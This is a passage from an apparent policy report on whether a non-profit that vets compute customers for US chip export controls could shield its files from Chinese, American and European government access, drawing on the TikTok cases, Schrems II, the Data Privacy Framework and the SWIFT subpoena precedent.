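The remaining risk is the staff. The US government's counterintelligence centre has warned that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist the intelligence services (NCSC, 2023). The non-profit's researcher in Shanghai would be in the same position. The safest arrangement is to let her send documents to Dublin but give her no login to the database, so that she can reveal only the papers she collected herself. A Chinese citizen who works in Dublin is harder to plan for. Ireland would not enforce Article 7 against him, but Chinese officials could still approach his parents, or him on his next visit home.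 A rule that nobody can open a complete file alone would be better than refusing to hire Chinese nationals, which would probably break Irish discrimination law and would exclude the people best able to read the records.

### Project Texas and the American courts

TikTok tried to solve a similar problem by having a company in another country hold its data. Under Project Texas, it set up a Delaware company, TikTok U.S. Data Security, and moved the American version of the app into a cloud run by Oracle, an American software company. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) describes the security agreement that TikTok offered the US government in August 2022. The government would approve the Delaware company's senior managers, Oracle would inspect the source code, and in some circumstances officials could order TikTok to shut down the American service.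 ByteDance could see personal data such as usernames and passwords only under restricted procedures. Other data, including encrypted telephone numbers and data users had agreed to share, could still go to ByteDance.

The government rejected the offer after more than two years of talks. Some American data would still have reached China, and ByteDance executives would still have directed TikTok's American business. ByteDance would also have kept control of the source code that Oracle was supposed to check, and officials doubted that Oracle could check it well enough. They also predicted that the Delaware company's staff "would not resist demands to comply", even if they knew that Beijing was behind the demands. Former employees had already described colleagues sharing American user data on internal systems that ByteDance staff in China could open.

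In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control of the American service. TikTok sued. Its witnesses said a sale was impractical because the American app was "highly integrated" with ByteDance, but this hurt TikTok's case because that integration was what the government feared. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025.

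Neither court examined Chinese law closely. The D.C. Circuit relied on American officials' sworn statements and cited the National Security Law of 2015 and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 as examples. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court covered ByteDance's duties to help Chinese intelligence and give the state access to its data in one sentence, based largely on a congressional report. TikTok argued mainly that Beijing was "unlikely" to demand American data from it because it had better ways to get it. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction and held that the U.S. law could stand even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way.

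The rulings therefore reveal little about what Article 7 means, but they show how Washington would treat a vetting body with a Chinese parent. Suppose the Beijing non-profit gave its files to an independent trustee in Dublin. BIS would ask who wrote the trustee's software, who could dismiss its managers and which data still went to Beijing, and any remaining link would count against it. The non-profit's advantage over TikTok is that its Dublin office could run without daily help from Beijing, but an office that independent would have little need for a seat in China.

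ByteDance gave up more than Project Texas had required. President Trump postponed enforcement of the ban for a year. In January 2026 a new joint venture, in which ByteDance keeps just under 20 per cent, took over responsibility for American users' data.

### The Irish decision

Ireland's data protection regulator reached its own view of Chinese law without making any claim about national security. Its case began in September 2021 and concerned Europeans' data that TikTok kept in Singapore and the United States but that staff in China could open remotely. On 2 May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a fine of €530 million. According to CyberInsider, €485 million of this was for unlawful transfers and €45 million was for failing to inform users properly. The regulator also gave TikTok six months to make its data handling comply with EU law, and required it to suspend the transfers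 if it missed that deadline.

EU law required TikTok to show that the data had protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's even when someone opened it from China, so the regulator did not need to show that any Chinese official had read it. *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*, from Privacy Laws & Business, quotes deputy commissioner Graham Doyle as saying that the company "failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate" this protection. In its own legal assessment, TikTok had listed China's counter-espionage, anti-terrorism, cybersecurity and intelligence laws as materially different from European standards, but it had not properly assessed what those laws meant for the data.

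Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the ruling as the first enforcement decision on transfers to China, and the first about remote access instead of storage. Even if the non-profit kept its files on a server in Dublin, the regulator could treat it as a transfer to China when an analyst in Beijing opened a European director's passport scan. The non-profit would then have to make the case about Chinese law that TikTok could not.

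TikTok also damaged its credibility. It admitted during the inquiry that it had kept some European data in China, after earlier denying it (Fortune, 2025). The regulator opened a second inquiry into that storage in July 2025.

TikTok appealed. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the finding against the company and the whole fine, but told the regulator to reconsider the order to suspend transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). The court's objection to that order was procedural, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026), and the regulator said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to seek fresh sanctions. The decision to send the order back therefore did not vindicate Chinese law.

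TikTok says Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data and that it has never provided any. That may well be true, and neither the Irish regulator nor the American courts found otherwise. But Article 7 would forbid a company in China to disclose an intelligence request, so outsiders would hear the same denial whether or not a request had been made.

### Ownership papers in Shenzhen

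Suppose the non-profit settles in Dublin instead, and the Singapore company disputes the finding about its parent, saying the Shenzhen company sold its majority stake last spring to a fund run from Singapore. To check this, the non-profit needs the sale contract, the current share register and the identity papers of the people behind the fund. The Shenzhen company has them all.

Another American rule could require the body to look further into who owns its customers. The Affiliates Rule extends export restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by certain blacklisted companies. BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 2025 during trade talks with Beijing. *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026), an alert from the law firm Parker Poe, warns that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies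 from obtaining the ownership data the rule requires.

At least four Chinese laws could stand in the way:

- The Data Security Law bans sending data to foreign law enforcement bodies without approval. The non-profit is a private organisation, so the ban does not obviously apply, but the Shenzhen company knows that BIS will receive the conclusion. A cautious lawyer there would ask for approval first.
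- The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has a similar ban for personal data. It also generally requires a company that relies on consent to get each person's separate agreement before sending their details abroad.
- The Counterespionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. The English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) includes illegally providing any document or data related to national security. NCSC points out that the law does not define such material. A share register could qualify if a state fund or a military supplier appears in it.
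- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. A company that suffers from a breach can sue in a Chinese court.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is the hardest to avoid because it concerns the purpose of the vetting, not the type of document or where it is stored. The law does not mention ownership records, and it is debatable whether chip controls count as discriminatory measures. But in May 2025, after BIS warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking this law.

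A Dublin body with no assets in China could ignore a Chinese judgment, but a researcher it employed in Shanghai would have to comply. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that runs background checks on companies, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval, and did not release the last of the five until 2025.

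If the Shenzhen company refuses to send its papers, or waits months for approval, the non-profit can only report that it could not verify the sale. The operator in Johor would then probably have to apply for a licence or turn the order away. The Chinese rules would protect the ownership records but harm the company that wanted the chips.

Auditors have faced a similar dispute. American law requires a US regulator to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, but for more than a decade China refused to let it inspect auditors' working papers there. The Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms also withheld papers from American fraud investigators, citing Chinese law. In 2014 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered those affiliates suspended for six months, and they settled the next year for $500,000 each. China allowed full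 inspections only in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. The inspectors read the papers in Hong Kong under an agreement between the two countries' regulators, which no accounting firm could have negotiated itself.

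## A seat in the European Union: the Schrems II ruling and data transfers

Dublin has come up as the alternative to Virginia and Beijing, partly because the European Union restricts exports of personal data more tightly than most governments. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, would limit what the Dublin data centre could send to a vetting body in Virginia, and what a vetting body in Dublin could send to Washington. The leading case on those limits, Schrems II, began with a complaint about Facebook.

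### From a Facebook complaint to Schrems II

In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to its American parent. The regulator refused because the European Commission had found in 2000 that companies in a scheme called Safe Harbour protected data well enough. Such a finding, called an adequacy decision, lets data leave the EU without further permission. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the Safe Harbour decision.

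Facebook then explained that it mostly relied on standard contractual clauses, terms drafted by the Commission in which a foreign recipient promises to handle data by European standards. Schrems replied that American law obliged Facebook to give data to the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI regardless of what it had promised. While the case was on its way to the Court of Justice, the Commission replaced Safe Harbour with a new scheme, Privacy Shield, so the judges examined both the clauses and Privacy Shield.

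The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in July 2020 on *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems*, usually called Schrems II. The court first had to decide whether EU law applied, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. It held that this exception covers only the member states' own security, and that the GDPR applies when one company sends data to another for commercial reasons, even if a foreign intelligence agency may later read the data.

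The court then held that a foreign country's law must in practice give protection "essentially equivalent" to that of the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though it need not be identical to EU law. The same standard applies to adequacy decisions and to standard contractual clauses. Anyone who relies on the clauses must therefore consider the recipient's government as well as the contract.

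The Charter allows a government to intrude on privacy only as far as strictly necessary, under a law that itself sets clear limits, and American surveillance law failed this test. Section 702 set no such limits for foreigners, and the surveillance court did not check whether agencies had chosen each target properly. Executive Order 12333, under which the NSA can copy data travelling to the United States through undersea cables, allowed bulk collection without any judicial review. A presidential directive restricted surveillance under both, but the US government conceded that people could not enforce it in court.

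The other reason was the lack of a remedy. Privacy Shield let Europeans complain to an ombudsperson, but the secretary of state appointed this State Department official and could dismiss them without special safeguards. The judges saw no evidence that the ombudsperson could give the intelligence agencies binding orders. They therefore struck down Privacy Shield with immediate effect.

The court upheld the standard clauses, finding that they could still work even though a contract cannot bind the NSA, because they require the parties to stop transfers when the recipient cannot comply with them. Before sending any data, the exporter and recipient must check whether the destination's law allows the recipient to comply. If it does not, the exporter must add safeguards that make up for the missing protection, or stop sending data. If it does neither, the regulator must suspend or ban the transfers.

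One of the clauses could help outsiders tell that a custodian had given in. Even if a gag order prevents the recipient from disclosing a government demand, the recipient must tell the exporter that it can no longer comply with the contract. Staff at the Dublin data centre would then know that something was wrong in Virginia. But an American court might treat even that warning as a breach of the gag order, and a frightened recipient might not send it. The Commission's revised clauses of 2021 also require recipients to challenge demands that they have reasonable grounds to think unlawful.

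### Corporate secrets and foreign orders

The GDPR protects information about living people. A customer file contains plenty of that, such as the finance director's date of birth. But the number of chips the Singapore company rents, their stated purpose and the identity of the Cayman company that holds its shares are mostly corporate information. Schrems II does not restrict the export of corporate information, although the company may care more about these details than about the personal data in its file.

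The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, fills part of this gap. It requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would break EU or national law. This helps if the Dublin data centre or the non-profit's cloud host receives the demand. The Act probably does not bind the non-profit itself, because it sells vetting rather than data processing.

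Schrems II does not prevent an American grand jury from issuing a subpoena. The ruling restricts the company that sends data out of the EU, so it is most useful before anyone demands the data. If a passport scan stays in Dublin, American police cannot seize it from a server in Virginia.

Even companies bound by the ruling have sometimes been slow to comply. Facebook kept sending data to the United States under the clauses for almost three years after it. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined its parent, Meta, €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision that July, so Meta never had to stop.

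Individuals can also claim compensation, even from the European Commission, which issues the adequacy decisions. Wery (2025), in *L'arroseur arrosé*, describes how the EU's General Court held the Commission liable because a "sign in with Facebook" option on its website sent a visitor's data to the United States. The court awarded only €400, but a body with thousands of files could face thousands of such claims.

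### The Data Privacy Framework

The adequacy decision that let Meta continue its data transfers approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Nash (2025) explains in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that American companies still certify their own compliance with a set of privacy principles, as they did under the two earlier schemes. The main changes concern government surveillance. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022 limits electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also led to a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from Europeans and can bind the intelligence agencies. The court tells complainants only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, not whether the agencies had collected anything.

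Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the adequacy decision. The General Court refused on 3 September 2025. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) summarises its reasons. The General Court found the review court independent enough because the attorney general appoints its judges after consulting a separate oversight board and can dismiss them only for good cause. It accepted that the executive, rather than Congress, had created the review court, because essential equivalence concerns the safeguards and not the form of the institution. It also found that Schrems II did not require agencies to get permission before collecting data in bulk, as long as a court could review the collection afterwards.

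The law firm WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* points out that the General Court considered only the law and facts of July 2023 when it upheld the framework. Since then, President Trump has dismissed the three Democratic members of the oversight board, which left it without a quorum, as Nash notes. Allioui's *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (2025) argues that the Court of Justice has previously judged adequacy by the situation at the time of the case, and that the General Court was less demanding than the Schrems rulings. If Allioui is right about which date applies, the dismissals could matter a great deal on appeal.

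Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he makes four arguments:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not guarantee its independence.
- The executive cannot create the kind of tribunal that the Charter requires, which must be "previously established by law".
- European case law does require a judge or independent authority to approve bulk collection in advance.
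- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

The Court of Justice may never rule on these arguments. The law professor Theodore Christakis, quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects it to reject the appeal because the framework affects Latombe no differently from millions of other internet users, a question the General Court had skipped. A dismissal on this ground would leave the framework in force without a ruling on whether American law is adequate.

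Another threat to the framework emerged on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC polices companies in the framework. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision, and its article *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* called on the European Commission to withdraw the decision. The group added that the review court is part of the executive, and that its independence rests on an order that President Trump could change at any time.

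The Commission takes a calmer view, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Commission official Louisa Klingvall said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access. That is a fair answer about the FTC, but a vetting body's customers worry mainly about government access, which is the subject of noyb's point about the review court.

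As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework. Schrems was preparing his own challenge but had not filed it.

### A passport sent from Dublin to Virginia

If the non-profit is based in Virginia and a customer gives the Dublin data centre a director's passport to pass on, the data centre may not be able to use the framework to send it. Only organisations that the FTC or the Department of Transportation can regulate may join, and the FTC generally has no authority over non-profits. It does have authority over some that bring their members financial benefits, as trade associations do, so the non-profit might qualify if the data centres were its members, though it should not count on this.

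The data centre would then need the standard clauses and a written assessment of American law. For the assessment, it could draw on the Commission's findings, because the protections in the 2022 executive order apply to European data however it reaches the United States. So the data centre can probably send the passport lawfully today. But if the Court of Justice finds those protections inadequate, or a president revokes the order, the assessment will fail along with the framework.

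Encryption would not solve the problem, because the analyst in Virginia has to look at the passport. In guidance from 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted encryption as a safeguard if the recipient only stores the data and the keys stay in Europe. The Board knew of no technical measure that would work when the recipient needs to read the data and the recipient's government has powers that go too far.

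It would be safer for an analyst in Dublin to check the director's passport and send Virginia only the result. Alternatively, the Singapore company could upload the passport straight to Virginia. The company would not usually be exporting data from the EU, so it would not need the clauses. A German customer that uploaded an employee's passport to Virginia would be an exporter itself.

### A conclusion that names a person

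If the non-profit is in Dublin, it can send most of its conclusions to Washington without difficulty. None of the three findings about the Singapore company, for example, identifies a person. But if the ownership chart ends with a man in Shenzhen who controls the customer through several companies, BIS may want his name.

The usual routes are closed. BIS cannot join a framework for companies, and would hardly sign clauses that submit it to Irish courts. That leaves the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR:

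- The man can give explicit consent, but he can withdraw it, and he may not be free to refuse if his company would lose its chips.
- The non-profit can send data that is necessary for important reasons of public interest, but EU or national law must recognise that interest. An American chip rule is not enough by itself.
- It can send data that a legal claim requires, which might cover a dispute over a particular licence but not routine reports.

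The Board's guidelines also limit the use of such exceptions for large, systematic transfers. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports that in October 2026 a campaigner for "accidental" Americans, US citizens who often have few ties to the country, asked the Board to confirm that those limits still apply to automatic exchanges of tax information. A vetting body that sent the US government a list of names every week would invite the same objection.

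The non-profit could therefore name someone in exceptional cases, but should leave names out of its normal reports. It could instead report that a person living in a listed country controls the customer, and add a reference number that only the Dublin office can match to a name. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that such coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically identify the person. BIS might be able to identify the person by looking up the company's owners elsewhere, so the code reduces the legal risk but does not remove it.

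### Article 48 and the rest of the file

BIS may doubt the body's conclusion about a customer, or a grand jury may want the ownership chart and passports behind it. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or agency decision that requires someone to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under the treaty between Ireland and the United States, American prosecutors would send a request to the Irish authorities, who could use Irish legal powers to obtain the file.

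Article 48 is an incomplete blocking law because it leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfers intact. Under the Board's guidance, a company may answer a foreign order directly if it has a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending it abroad. An American subpoena does not count as a "legal obligation" that justifies disclosure, because that obligation must come from EU or member-state law. The Commission took a similar position in a brief to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, preferring requests made through treaties but accepting that the GDPR might sometimes permit direct disclosure.

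Without such grounds, a Dublin body that obeyed the subpoena would risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An Irish court would therefore recognise its legal right to refuse. An American court would give that right less weight. In 2019 a federal judge in California ordered the security company Zscaler to produce a British employee's emails despite its objections under the GDPR. If the Dublin body had staff or money in Virginia, it could face penalties in both Ireland and the United States.

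The treaty route protects the file mainly by slowing the demand and involving the Irish authorities. Once an Irish court orders disclosure, the non-profit must comply. But the treaty covers criminal matters, so a licensing official could not use it merely to double-check a conclusion. The EU's older blocking statute would not help because it covers listed American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, not chip controls.

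### Why a treaty-based body is still abroad

A treaty-based body would still face these restrictions, even if its office were in Dublin, because the GDPR applies the same transfer rules to international organisations as to foreign countries. The regulation defines an international organisation as one governed by public international law, or any other body that countries set up by agreement. If the data centre sent a passport to such a body across the street, it would be making an international transfer.

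The rule makes sense because an international organisation usually has immunity from local courts and regulators. An Irish regulator could not inspect its database or fine it, so the director would lose much of the GDPR's protection even though the passport had stayed in the same city. The recitals that the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted in Schrems II also extend this protection to onward transfers, which would include a conclusion that the treaty-based body later sent to Washington.

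The Commission can adopt an adequacy decision for an international organisation, and first did so in July 2025 for the European Patent Organisation, which has its seat in Munich and its own data protection rules and supervisors. A new vetting body would need a similar decision. Without one, the data centre would have to rely on the standard clauses, which require the recipient to accept the authority of a European regulator and court. An international organisation could hardly sign them without giving up some of its immunity.

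The states drafting the body's founding treaty could avoid part of this conflict by including privacy rules, an independent supervisor and a tribunal to hear complaints from directors and customers. The European Commission could then assess whether these safeguards were adequate.

### Orders from prosecutors in other member states

A seat in the EU also exposes the non-profit to demands for data from European governments. Since 18 August 2026 the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send orders for data directly to a service provider in another. Every member state except Denmark takes part. The provider normally has 10 days to hand over the data, or 8 hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. A separate order can make it preserve data for 60 days while the authorities prepare a request. Providers that disobey face fines of up to 2 per cent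 of their worldwide turnover.

The safeguards depend on the type of data. An order for messages or most data about communications needs a judge's approval and is generally limited to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities must usually also notify the provider's own country, which has 10 days to object. But a prosecutor can request a customer's name, address and payment details for any crime, and need not notify that country. A French prosecutor could therefore get these details from the Dublin data centre without notifying Ireland.

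The non-profit vetting body is probably outside the regulation. The regulation covers communications services, domain-name and IP address services, online services that let users communicate with each other, and online services that store or process data for users, if storage is a defining part of the service. A company that rents out chips and keeps its customers' training data probably qualifies. The vetting body stores passports only to check them. If it offered customers a permanent online vault for their documents, its argument for being outside the regulation would be much weaker.

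Being outside the regulation does not prevent authorities from obtaining the files. Irish police can ask a judge for a search warrant, and prosecutors elsewhere can ask Ireland for help under older treaties. These routes at least involve the Irish authorities, who could refuse a foreign request on grounds the treaties allow.

### European intelligence agencies

The test in Schrems II does not apply in the same way to the EU's own governments. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so the GDPR does not cover an agency that collects data with its own equipment. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but the European Court of Human Rights gives governments more freedom in this area than the Court of Justice does, as Allioui notes.

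In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law applies when a member state orders communications companies to keep or hand over data, even if the state cites national security. Governments have struggled to comply, and cases continue. In April 2026 the court heard a challenge to a Belgian law on the retention of traffic and location data, according to its *Hearing* notice. These cases mostly concern telephone and internet companies, so they offer a vetting body only indirect protection.

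An informal request may be harder to guard against than an order. Dutch law lets the intelligence services ask anyone for data, and exempts those who agree from the usual privacy restrictions. Ireland's Data Protection Act of 2018 similarly lets a custodian use personal data for a new purpose if that is necessary and proportionate to prevent a threat to national security or investigate a crime. A Dublin body could therefore refuse an informal police request, but it could often lawfully comply without telling the customer. Its charter would need to forbid voluntary disclosure, and someone outside the body would need to check the access logs.

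## SWIFT: a Belgian body that answered American subpoenas

The closest precedent for a vetting body in Dublin is the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, which is based near Brussels. SWIFT carries the messages in which banks tell each other to make payments. It does not move money, but its messages show who paid whom, how much and when, and may include a person's name, address, account number and national identity number. SWIFT works for banks but holds data on the banks' customers, much as the non-profit would work for data centres but hold files on their customers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, SWIFT gave the US Treasury large sets of these messages for almost five years before the public found out.

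### Owners and overseers

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law. Its member institutions own it and elect its board, according to the payments website PayAtlas. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use the network, and no single bank or government controls it. Despite this multinational ownership, SWIFT handed over files in response to American subpoenas.

Central banks from the G10, a group of rich countries, also oversee SWIFT. They formalised this oversight in 1997, according to Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*. The National Bank of Belgium leads the work because SWIFT is based in Belgium. The National Bank of Belgium (2024) lists the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan among the other overseers.

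The overseers' job is to keep the network reliable, not to protect customers' privacy. Three days after newspapers disclosed the Treasury's subpoenas in June 2006, the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) explained that the overseers monitor SWIFT only where financial stability is at stake. The subpoenas were therefore outside their role, and they had no authority to approve or prohibit SWIFT's compliance. The European Central Bank later told the European Parliament that the overseers had known about the subpoenas since 2002, but that secrecy rules had barred them from telling anyone. A vetting body with equally distinguished overseers could get no help from them against government demands, unless its charter let them decide on those demands and report them to someone outside.

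### The subpoenas in Virginia

SWIFT used to keep identical copies of its messages in two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed. The message for a payment from Dublin to Milan was therefore also stored in the United States. Shortly after the 2001 attacks, the Treasury began serving SWIFT's American arm with administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge. This effort, called the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, was secret at the time, according to a document published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

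SWIFT could have challenged the subpoenas in court, but its chances were poor because an American judge would have been ruling on records held in Virginia, in a terrorism investigation, soon after the attacks. SWIFT negotiated instead. It could not search its archive for a suspect's name, so the Treasury demanded whole categories of messages and searched them itself. In return, the Treasury agreed to search the messages only for terrorism investigations and to record a reason for each search. SWIFT's representatives could also watch the searches and stop them, and an outside firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, audited the system. Privacy campaigners objected that Booz Allen was a large US government contractor.

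SWIFT had some bargaining power even though its data was in Virginia. *The New York Times* reported that SWIFT's executives considered pulling out in 2003 and stayed only after senior officials, including Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, intervened. The Treasury then agreed to new controls. But the bank customers whose data was involved had no say in these talks, and nobody outside could check whether the Treasury kept to the terms.

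### What the European regulators found

*The New York Times* and other newspapers revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. That September the Belgian privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law. SWIFT had argued that it merely processed data on the banks' instructions. The commission replied that SWIFT had itself made important decisions about the data, including how to deal with the Treasury, and so had the full duties of a data controller. It also found that SWIFT had failed to inform people properly or to ensure that their data was adequately protected in the United States. The commission accepted that SWIFT was caught between American and European law, but thought it should have consulted European authorities much earlier.

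In November 2006 the EU's national data protection authorities jointly reached a similar conclusion, and added that the banks shared responsibility. SWIFT paid no fine, and the subpoenas continued. A vetting body should also expect to be treated as a controller, since it would decide for itself which documents to collect and what to conclude from them.

The EU then asked Washington for assurances. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature of the Agreement* (2010) recounts that in June 2007 the Treasury unilaterally committed to use European data only against terrorism, to search it only where it already had evidence of a link to terrorism, and to delete it after a set period. The Commission appointed a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to check compliance. His first report, in December 2008, found that the Treasury was keeping these commitments and that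 American authorities had passed about 1,400 leads to EU member states since 2002.

The Belgian commission also closed its case in 2008. According to SWIFT (2010), it concluded that SWIFT had complied with Belgian law in answering the subpoenas. So SWIFT went from breaking the law to obeying it within about two years, while still sending data to the same department in Washington. The main changes were to the safeguards and openness around the transfers.

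### Moving the messages and voting down the deal

In 2007 SWIFT announced a plan to divide its network into a European and an American zone. It added a data centre in Switzerland so that messages within the European zone would be backed up there instead of in Virginia. SWIFT said it wanted more capacity and resilience, wider commercial appeal and better protection for customer data. The new system started on 1 January 2010, and the Treasury lost a significant volume of the data it had been receiving.

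A Council of the European Union paper shows that in July 2009, because of the planned move, European governments authorised talks on an agreement to continue the data transfers. They signed an interim deal, with a maximum term of nine months, on 30 November 2009, the day before the Lisbon Treaty took effect and gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Finextra's *Parliament votes to scrap EU-US Swift data transfer deal* reports that ministers had hurried to avoid objections from the Parliament.

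The Parliament voted anyway, because the deal still needed its consent. On 11 February 2010, after heavy American lobbying, it rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. According to the press release in Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*, members were worried about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity. The European Commission says no data moved under the interim deal, and that the Treasury still could not access the messages on SWIFT's EU server.

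The gap lasted seven months. The governments authorised new talks in May, the Parliament approved a revised agreement in July, and it came into force on 1 August 2010.

### How the 2010 agreement works

The text, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), sets out the procedure:

1. The Treasury serves a request on SWIFT in the United States, under American law, for data stored in the EU. It sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
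2. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, shows why the Treasury needs it, is as narrow as possible, and leaves out the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for euro transfers within Europe.
3. Once Europol confirms this, the request is legally binding in the EU as well as the United States. SWIFT must send the data and keep a log of what it sent.
4. Treasury analysts may search the data only if they already have reason to believe that the subject is linked to terrorism or its financing. The agreement bans data mining and automated profiling.
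5. Overseers, some chosen by SWIFT and at least one by the European Commission, review the searches and can block them.
6. The Treasury deletes messages that its analysts have not extracted within five years of receiving them.

The third step matters most for a custodian. Before 2010, SWIFT could argue that European law barred it from obeying an American order. Now European law requires SWIFT to obey any such order that Europol has approved, and treats SWIFT as having met all its duties on the transfer. If SWIFT objects, its only remedies under the agreement are those available under American law. A similar agreement on compute would free the Dublin non-profit from the conflict between an American subpoena and the GDPR, but would also take away its right to refuse the subpoena.

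No judge takes part in the European check. The Parliament had wanted a judicial authority to receive the requests, but the negotiators chose Europol, a police agency that also benefits from the results. Europol and member states can ask the Treasury to search the data for them, and almost half of the programme's leads go to Europol. For a body that vets compute customers, a rough equivalent would be a counter-intelligence service deciding whether BIS really needed to see an ownership chart.

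### Six reviews

European and American officials review the agreement together every few years. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which presents the sixth review, found that both sides applied the safeguards properly from December 2018 to November 2021.

Europol received 33 requests in those three years and approved every one, taking two days on average. A typical request was 136 pages long. The Treasury had learned over the years what Europol wanted to see, so the approvals don't prove that Europol was careless. But Europol had also approved the early requests, which its own data protection supervisors complained in 2011 were too abstract to check.

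The overseers in Washington appear to be a stronger safeguard. SWIFT employed three of them full-time, and the Commission appointed another. They checked all 29,807 searches in the period, questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. The Treasury did not pass on any results until the overseers had finished, even when they reviewed a search after it had been run. The review team also checked 20 searches and found no violations, although the Treasury withheld some details of these because investigations were still under way.

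The Europeans sent the Treasury 508 requests for searches under the programme and received 47,845 leads in reply, each summarising one relevant financial transaction. American investigators sent another 10,884 leads without being asked.

Deletion has been a harder problem. The second review, in 2012, called for closer monitoring of how the Treasury deleted data more than five years old (EuropaWire, 2012). In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had accidentally kept some old data while moving files to new storage. Analysts could not search this copy, and auditors watched the Treasury delete it a week later. The European Commission was less satisfied with the handling of messages that an analyst opens for a few seconds and then closes. These count as extracted, so the five-year limit does not apply. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them, though the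 Treasury was working on a technical fix.

Outsiders cannot judge the scale of the programme. The Treasury refuses to publish how many messages it receives, saying terrorists could work out which message types and regions to avoid. The European reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury checked their report for classified details before publication. Individuals can ask whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but not whether it holds their data. No one had made such a request during the period, or brought a claim for redress since the agreement began, so these protections were untested.

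The reviewers also relied on the Treasury's word about what happened outside the agreement. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had been spying on SWIFT's network. The Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission accepted American assurances and left it in force. In the sixth review the Treasury repeated that no part of the US government had collected messages from SWIFT in the EU since August 2010 except under the agreement. That may be true, but an overseer who watches Treasury analysts would not see an intelligence agency copying data elsewhere.

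The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American body independent of the Treasury, examined the programme and concluded in 2020 that it was valuable and protected privacy appropriately. It also made four recommendations, including clearer written guidance for analysts. The board has since lost its quorum.

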